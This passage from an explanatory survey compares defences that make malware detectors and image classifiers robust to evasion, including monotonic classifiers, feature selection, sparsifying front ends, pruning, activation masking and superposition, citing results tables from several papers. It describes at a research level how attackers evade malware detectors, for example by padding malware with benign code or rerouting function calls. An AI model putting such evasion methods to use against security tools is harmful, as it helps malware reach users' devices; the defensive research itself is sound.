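The results for both attacks suggest using conserved features to make the simulated attacker more realistic, while letting the classifier use the other features too. Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments could serve as conserved features in spam. A spammer who wants people to visit a website usually has to include a link. But legitimate emails contain links too, and the spammer can change the address, so a filter couldn't rely on links alone.

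### Scores that can only rise

Some features are easy to change in one direction and hard to change in the other. A malware author can import extra library functions without using them, but removing one that the program needs may break it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used this asymmetry to build a classifier whose malice score never falls when a feature increases. Such a classifier is monotonic, which means that

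if x ≤ x′ for every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Here f is the score, x is the original file and x′ is the modified one. If the attacker can only raise features, f(x′) is at least as high as f(x), so the classifier still catches any file it caught before the changes. This is true however many features the attacker raises and however well they know the classifier.

A linear classifier is monotonic if it has no negative weights. Dropping "meeting" and "thanks", as in asymmetrical selection, would make the five-word spam filter monotonic, but a spammer could still evade it by misspelling "pills". Monotonicity guarantees protection against evasion only if the attacker can't lower any feature with a positive weight.

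If attackers can only lower a feature, a designer can still use it by reversing it. For example, removing a trusted digital signature from a program is easy, but obtaining one is supposed to be hard. The designer can therefore use "has no trusted signature" as the feature, which the attacker can only raise. Li et al. (2020) note in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that each feature must be one that attackers can add or remove, but not both.

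Incer and colleagues applied this rule to the features of an existing Windows malware detector. They kept 8 of the 13 feature categories, including imported functions and the files that a program opens. The categories they dropped included the internet addresses that a program contacts, which an attacker can easily change. An attacker can also choose whether a program loads a function at startup or while running, so Incer and colleagues merged the two cases into one feature, much like an equivalence class.

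Some attackers can remove features as well as add them. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compares monotonic classifiers with ones trained against both insertions and deletions. The monotonic classifiers had stronger guarantees against insertions, but those trained against both held up better against unrestricted attacks.

### What a monotonic classifier costs

In a monotonic classifier, no feature can count as evidence that a file is benign, which makes the classifier less accurate. Incer and colleagues trained and tested theirs on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of benign programs. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of a regular classifier with all the features, a loss they call the "cost of security".

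Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured the cost on 224,965 Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 |
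|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

All five attacks tested added benign code to malicious apps, and none evaded a monotonic detector. The most powerful one evaded the ordinary versions of the detectors at least 96% of the time.

MalSets is Herzog and colleagues' own design. The other detectors in the table check for 10,000 strings chosen from the training data, such as the names of permissions and functions, but MalSets accepts any string. It converts each string into a list of 200 numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across the whole app. Adding a string can raise these values but can't lower them, and none of them has a negative weight in the final score, so adding a string can't lower the score.

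The fixed list of 10,000 strings is itself a form of feature reduction, and it seems to hurt monotonic detectors in particular. If a benign app contains all the listed strings found in a malicious app, a monotonic detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Going by Herzog and colleagues' figures, this problem seems to affect 32% of malware with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with no limit. An ordinary detector could still separate the two apps by treating the benign app's other strings as evidence that it is benign.

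Monotonicity lowers performance whether or not attackers adapt, while its benefit depends on how many do. When the attacker altered every malicious app, and the monthly updates included the altered apps, the ordinary version of MalSets fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. It fell to 30.3% when the attacker kept altering the apps until they looked too benign to be flagged for an analyst. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4% in both cases, which was better than the ordinary version, but by less than two percentage points in the milder case.

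A defender can use monotonic classifiers alongside ordinary ones, as Microsoft has done in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. The monotonic classifiers catch less malware overall, but they find some that the ordinary ones miss because attackers have padded it with benign content. Microsoft reported that one monotonic classifier was the only classifier to block malware on about 200,000 devices a month. Adding benign content can't lower a monotonic classifier's score, but it can still lower the combined score if, for instance, the system averages the scores of all its classifiers.

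### Forty features against thousands

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) selected 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to change without the source code. These include the number of sections in a file, the number of imported functions, and signs that someone has removed a signature. The paper compares this set with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features.

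They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs and tested on malware from different families. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the detector had caught. They also report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious program a higher score than a random benign one:

| Model | AUC, 40 features | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER |
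|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |

Gimenez and colleagues define robustness as the share of decisions that at least one attack evaded, so a higher figure would mean a weaker model. This must be a mistake, because they describe nearest neighbours on EMBER, which scores 0%, as the most vulnerable model. The figures make sense if they are the share of programs that the detector still caught under every attack.

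For the random forest, the smaller set reduced successful evasions from 38 to 3 out of 200, while the AUC fell by 1.6 percentage points. Gimenez and colleagues consider this the best trade-off in the table. The two sets also contain different kinds of features, so the result doesn't show that having fewer features helps. A random set of 40 EMBER features would have been a useful comparison.

The choice of features matters for the monotonic models. On EMBER they were slightly less robust than the ordinary versions, because the attacker can lower some of EMBER's features by adding to a file. For example, one group of features records the proportions of different bytes. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, adding 1,000 other bytes lowers the proportion of zeros from 10% to 5%.

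### Learning which features are safe

Choosing the 40 features took expert knowledge. Gimenez and colleagues also tried to learn which features are safe from 1,033 examples of attacked programs. Their simplest method compares each program before and after an attack, and keeps only the features that no attack lowered. Results for this method and two others were:

| Method, using EMBER | Model | AUC | Robustness |
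|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic selection | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 97.6% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 85.5% | 100% |

Automatic selection did better than the experts' 40 features on both measures. Adversarial training kept all the features and had the highest AUC, but about 10 of the 200 programs still evaded detection. A defender can therefore gain most of the robustness without dropping any features. But the AUC covers all false alarm rates, including some that no antivirus company would accept, so it may hide differences that matter in practice.

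ERDALT can keep some features that automatic selection would drop. Suppose an attacker can replace a call to the function CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx. This lowers the CreateFile count by 1 and raises the CreateFileEx count by 1. Automatic selection drops the CreateFile count because the attacker can lower it. ERDALT instead starts with a linear layer, which calculates weighted sums of the features. If a sum gives CreateFile a weight of *u* and CreateFileEx a weight of *v*, the swap changes the sum by *v* − *u*, which training requires to be at least zero.

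If the attacker can also make the reverse swap, *u* − *v* must be at least zero too, so the two weights must be equal. The sum then counts both functions together. ERDALT can therefore learn an equivalence class from examples of attacks, without the designer listing its members.

The sums go into a monotonic neural network. No series of known changes can lower any of the sums, so none can lower the final score. Both parts seem to be necessary, since robustness was 96.0% with both, 91.0% with only the linear layer, and 71.5% with only the monotonic network.

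The proof assumes that each kind of change always has the same effect on the features. This is true of swapping one function call for another, but not of changing the proportions of bytes, since adding 1,000 bytes affects a small file more than a large one.

### An incomplete list of changes

All these methods need a list of the changes an attacker can make, and the list can be wrong or out of date. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures because attackers would struggle to obtain trusted ones. Microsoft has since described criminals who impersonated real businesses to get trusted certificates, then used them to sign malware such as LockerGoga, a ransomware program that emerged in early 2019. Microsoft's monotonic classifiers ignore certificates for this reason.

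The answer can also depend on the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the source code, which may be true of criminals who buy or rent malware. Its developers, however, can remove an imported function and get the same result another way. Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or disguise features, although they acknowledge that these are feasible.

Defenders can rarely restrict a classifier to features that attackers cannot change at all. Gimenez and colleagues reject this strategy for malware because attackers can change almost every feature at least partly, for example by adding useless content to a file.

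### Feature-level defences against file-level attacks

A defender with a good list of features may still prepare for the wrong kind of attack. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector that adapts to changes in malware by retraining every month on older programs and 500 recent ones. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network.

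They used two attacks. The feature-level attack changed every pixel slightly, without checking that the resulting image matched any working program. The realizable attack, MalGuise, rerouted some of the program's function calls through added code that does nothing harmful to the program's operation. Averaged over five months and three rates of false alarms, the results were:

| Detector | Feature-level attacks that succeeded | MalGuise attacks that succeeded | Unmodified malware caught |
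|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on feature-level attacks | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained on MalGuise, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each defence worked against the attack it was trained on but did not reliably protect against the other. The rise from 12.9% to 13.8% is well within the variation between months. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the changes to the image, which are dense in the first attack and sparse in MalGuise.

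This seems to conflict with Tong and colleagues' finding that training on feature-level attacks can protect against several realizable ones. But their simulated attacker mostly switched features on or off, as a real attacker does by adding or deleting objects, and it did not change the conserved features. Slight changes to every pixel don't correspond in the same way to anything a malware author can do. A feature-level test is therefore a poor basis for deciding which features to drop, unless its changes resemble those attackers can make to actual files.

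Li and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, running two detectors, each trained against one of the attacks, and flagging a program if either detector does. An attacker would have to evade both at once, but false alarms could increase. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of benign programs, the pair would wrongly flag up to 2%.

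## Do the findings hold for neural networks that learn their own features?

Some of the findings hold. In neural networks, as in linear classifiers, dropping weakly predictive features can protect against dense attacks, though it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. But compressing a network's learned features into fewer dimensions can make the network easier to attack.

The designer of a spam filter chooses its features, whereas a neural network computes its own from raw inputs such as pixels. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, called its activations. The last layer usually works like a linear classifier on the previous layer's activations. A learned feature is a quantity the network computes along the way, such as how furry an image looks. It may be a single activation or a combination of several.

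A designer can reduce the inputs, the activations or the weights, but the attacker changes only the input. If the designer drops a pixel, changes to it no longer affect the output, but after dropping an activation, the attacker can still change every pixel, and most pixels also affect the activations that remain. The same is usually true after removing weights, because each pixel still affects the output through other weights. The designer therefore can't work out how much an attacker has to change by counting the activations or weights that remain.

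### One strong feature or many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which discarding features makes a classifier more robust but less accurate. The label is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other *d* features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for one class and −η for the other.

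Suppose *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum averages 300 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that adds them up is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, moves that average from 300 to −300, and the classifier is then nearly always wrong. The same attack doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the first feature, which is right 95% of the time.

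No classifier can escape this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under this attack is at most

δp/(1 − p),

where *p* is how often the first feature is right. With *p* = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 96% limits accuracy under attack to 76%, and 99% limits it to 19%. More training data wouldn't help, unlike in the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution of the data.

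The result depends on the attack being dense. An attacker who can change one feature completely defeats the one-feature classifier by reversing that feature. But if every feature must stay between −3 and 3, an attacker would have to change at least 50 of the weak features to bring their sum from 300 to zero.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with handwritten fives and sevens. They used a filter method of feature selection, ranking the pixels by their correlation with the label and training ordinary linear classifiers on the best ones. Beyond a certain number, adding pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under a dense attack. With only a few of the best pixels, ordinary training gave more robustness than adversarial training did. The result agrees with Bao and colleagues' finding for L-infinity attacks on digits.

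*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also reports the trade-off in larger networks, across 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to a curve fitted to the results, going from 70% to 80% accuracy roughly halves the L-infinity change needed for an attack. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to correlations that hold in the training data but fail when conditions change, much like the one between malicious PDF files and a missing author name.

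However, robustness doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly for digits. Discarding every weak feature can lower clean accuracy. In a variation on Tsipras and colleagues' example, *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calculates a clean accuracy of 94.4% for a classifier that uses both weak and robust features and 88.0% for one that uses only robust features.

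### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Tsipras and colleagues called the first feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this distinction a general definition and tested it on photographs. A feature *f* is useful if it correlates with the label *y*:

average of y f(x) > 0.

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the attacker has made the most harmful permitted change δ to each input:

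average of [min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. An example might be a faint texture that helps identify an animal but that an attacker can reverse without anyone noticing.

Designers can't delete such features directly, because they don't have a list of them. Ilyas and colleagues instead filtered the training images through a network that had already gone through adversarial training:

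1. Take a training image and record the robust network's activations just before its last layer.
2. Pick another training image at random, regardless of its label.
3. Adjust the second image's pixels until it produces nearly the same activations as the first.
4. Add the adjusted image to a new training set, with the first image's label.

The adjusted image has the features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from an image with an unrelated label, so they don't help to predict the new one. Ilyas and colleagues then trained an ordinary network on the new images and tested it on the original test images. For comparison, they repeated the process with an ordinary network as the filter. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

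| Training | No attack | L2 change up to 0.25 | L2 change up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered by robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered by ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Filtering through the robust network raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, although the final training included no attacks. Filtering can't replace adversarial training, which scored higher on every reported measure and is needed to build the filter.

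The attacker knew the trained network. To check that the attack was strong enough, Ilyas and colleagues ran it for up to 2,500 steps against a version of the network whose training images had started from random noise, and accuracy levelled off at 48.3%. Under attack, the same network reached 77.3% on its own filtered training images and 62.5% on new filtered images, so overfitting explains part of the gap between it and the robust network.

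In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are real patterns or accidents of the training data. They changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it as another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would get 10% right. The network got 63.3% right when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed replacement, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

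The patterns the attack exploited must therefore recur in new images. Some of a network's vulnerability is not overfitting, and more training data of the same kind won't remove it.

Later work narrowed these conclusions. Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh, who found that robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version, and Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that do not use non-robust features, so these features can't be the only cause of vulnerability. They also describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but ordinary training finds a non-robust one. In that case, discarding the non-robust feature does not reduce accuracy.

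### Keeping only the largest coefficients

A designer can also reduce an image without choosing pixels in advance. A wavelet transform rewrites the image as a weighted sum of simple patterns. In most natural images, a few of the weights, called coefficients, are large and the rest are close to zero.

In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) keep the *K* largest of an image's *N* coefficients, set the others to zero and turn the result back into an image for the classifier. They call this a sparsifying front end. Unlike ordinary feature selection, it can keep different coefficients for each image.

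The front end works against attackers who shift every pixel by up to ε. The shift spreads over many coefficients, so discarding most of them also discards most of the shift. Marzi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the attack's effect shrinks to about

K/N

of its original size if the attacker doesn't know about the front end. Keeping 2% of the coefficients would reduce it to about one fiftieth. An attacker who does know can aim at the coefficients that will remain, and the proof then allows an effect larger by a factor that grows with a power of log N.

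These results require that the *K* largest coefficients describe the image accurately and that the attack not change which coefficients are the largest. The second condition holds if the smallest coefficient kept is more than 2εM, where M is the largest L1 norm of any pattern. The proof also assumes that the classifier's weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, which is unlikely to be true after training. The limit for an informed attacker also requires each pattern to cover a small part of the image.

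The sparsifying front end worked well for a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Without this defense, a dense attack reduced the SVM's accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. Digit classifiers that used the front end lost only about 1% in accuracy against an uninformed attacker and 4% against an informed one. In a later test with a smaller attack, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) reported 98.4% accuracy against the uninformed attacker and 95.4% against the informed one, compared with 0.25% without the front end.

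Even the informed attacker in these tests assumed that the front end would keep the same coefficients after the attack. Marzi and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step attack could do better when the front end keeps many coefficients, but they did not test one because keeping many gives little protection. The front end is also poorly suited to stopping sparse attacks, because a large change to a few pixels, such as a sticker, can produce large coefficients, which the front end keeps.

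Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended the theory to neural networks built from units that output zero below a threshold and respond linearly above it. If an attack pushes few units across their thresholds, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier, so the front end should weaken the attack in a similar way. The argument is less reliable for a large one-step change, which can push many units across their thresholds.

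### Pruning the weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero to save memory and computation. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) points out that this method ignores robustness, so it has the same weakness as selecting words for clean accuracy alone. The paper describes an alternative, HYDRA, which learns an importance score for each weight during adversarial training, removes the weights with the lowest scores, and continues adversarially training the rest. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) surveys and benchmarks methods of this kind.

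Pruning can limit dense attacks for the same reason an L1 penalty can. If a unit in the first layer has 100 weights of 0.1, shifting every pixel by ε can move the unit's input by 10ε. Removing 80 of the weights lowers this to 2ε. But if further training raises the other 20 weights to 0.5, the input can move by 10ε again.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) found that a network with 80% of its weights removed withstood attacks better than an unpruned one at nearly every attack strength, in tests on two image collections that mix photographs with drawings and other styles. The advantage was largest at medium strengths, because the strongest attacks defeated both networks. The method was designed mainly to help networks handle unfamiliar image styles, and the paper cautions that this is a different property from resistance to attack. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of having fewer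 weights from the effect of the training used to choose which weights to keep.

A standard attack that uses the pruned network's gradients already accounts for the pruning, because pruning adds no extra step for the attacker to work around.

### Masking unstable activations

In *Less is More*, Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021) select features inside the network, separately for each image. They set to zero the 50 activations before the last layer that an attack changes most. In their first experiment, they found these activations by comparing the attacked image with the clean original. Zeroing them during both training and testing raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 47.3% to 81.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.7% to 83.2%.

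A real defender doesn't have the clean original, so this result is at best an upper limit on what masking could achieve. The mask may also reveal the true class, since that class affects which activations change most. A network trained with these masks could learn to identify the class from the pattern of zeros. When Ozfatura and colleagues applied the masks only during testing, accuracy under attack fell to 39.3%.

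Their practical version makes a small change of its own to the incoming image, chosen to reduce the total size of the activations. It then masks the 50 activations that this change affects most. A simpler version skips the mask and classifies the adjusted image directly. The results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
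| Adversarial training | 84.7% | 47.3% | 59.0% | 23.9% |
| Adjusting and masking | 82.2% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 28.6% |
| Adjusting only | 82.0% | 54.6% | 57.6% | 29.3% |

Part of the gain may come from label smoothing, which both new methods used but the adversarial training in the first row did not. The gain may also look larger because the table gives results from the end of training, when robust overfitting had already lowered the first row's CIFAR-10 figure from its best value of 49.3%.

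More importantly, Ozfatura and colleagues measured these accuracies with a standard 20-step attack, which they do not describe as adapted to the masking. An attacker who knew about the masking could search for an image that is still misclassified after it is applied. The 63.4% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the front end's results, which were measured against an informed attacker, though on a much easier task.

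### Too many features in too few dimensions

A layer of a neural network can represent more learned features than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. The network stores each feature as a direction in the space of those activations. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly changes the values the network computes for others.

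If feature *i* has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the reading for feature *j* is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features *i*.

The interference in the reading of feature *j* is the sum, over all other features, of each feature's activation times its overlap with *j*. It is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But if 100 other features each overlap with *j* by 0.1, an attacker who activates each of them by only 0.05 shifts the reading by 0.5.

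*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this idea on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition by changing how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and for one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and a network trained normally had about twice as much interference as one trained adversarially.

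The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activations from a small number of features. Reconstruction worked better for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, which suggests these had less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack barely changed it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that measurements in trained networks rely on such indirect indicators.

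Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the number of dimensions directly. In an artificial task, a network with as many dimensions as classes resisted all 1,000 attempted attacks. With the number of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily lowered accuracy under attack. Attacks also worked on other networks whose features were arranged similarly. The share of attacks that transferred ranged from 5% when the features in the training data were independent to 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

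They then narrowed the layer before the last one in an image classifier. For each attack, they used the overlaps between classes to predict its side effects, such as lowering the score for "horse" while turning a truck into a car. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the results were:

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with predicted side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
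| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The last column shows how closely attacks followed the predicted pattern, not how often they succeeded. These results support the proposed mechanism, but the evidence that narrower networks are easier to fool comes mainly from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability.

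This qualifies Ilyas and colleagues' account, since the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps its direction separate and non-robust in one where it overlaps with others. Reducing dimensions is therefore different from reducing features. Representing the same ten classes in two dimensions increases interference, while having fewer features to represent could reduce it.

Strong regularisation can have a similar effect even if the designer removes nothing. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a form of L2 penalty, from 0.1 to 2.0 in a network with 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in its activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A spam filter's last layer is unlikely to run short of dimensions, because a single dimension can separate its two classes. Its earlier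 layers still could, because they may have to represent thousands of words and phrases.
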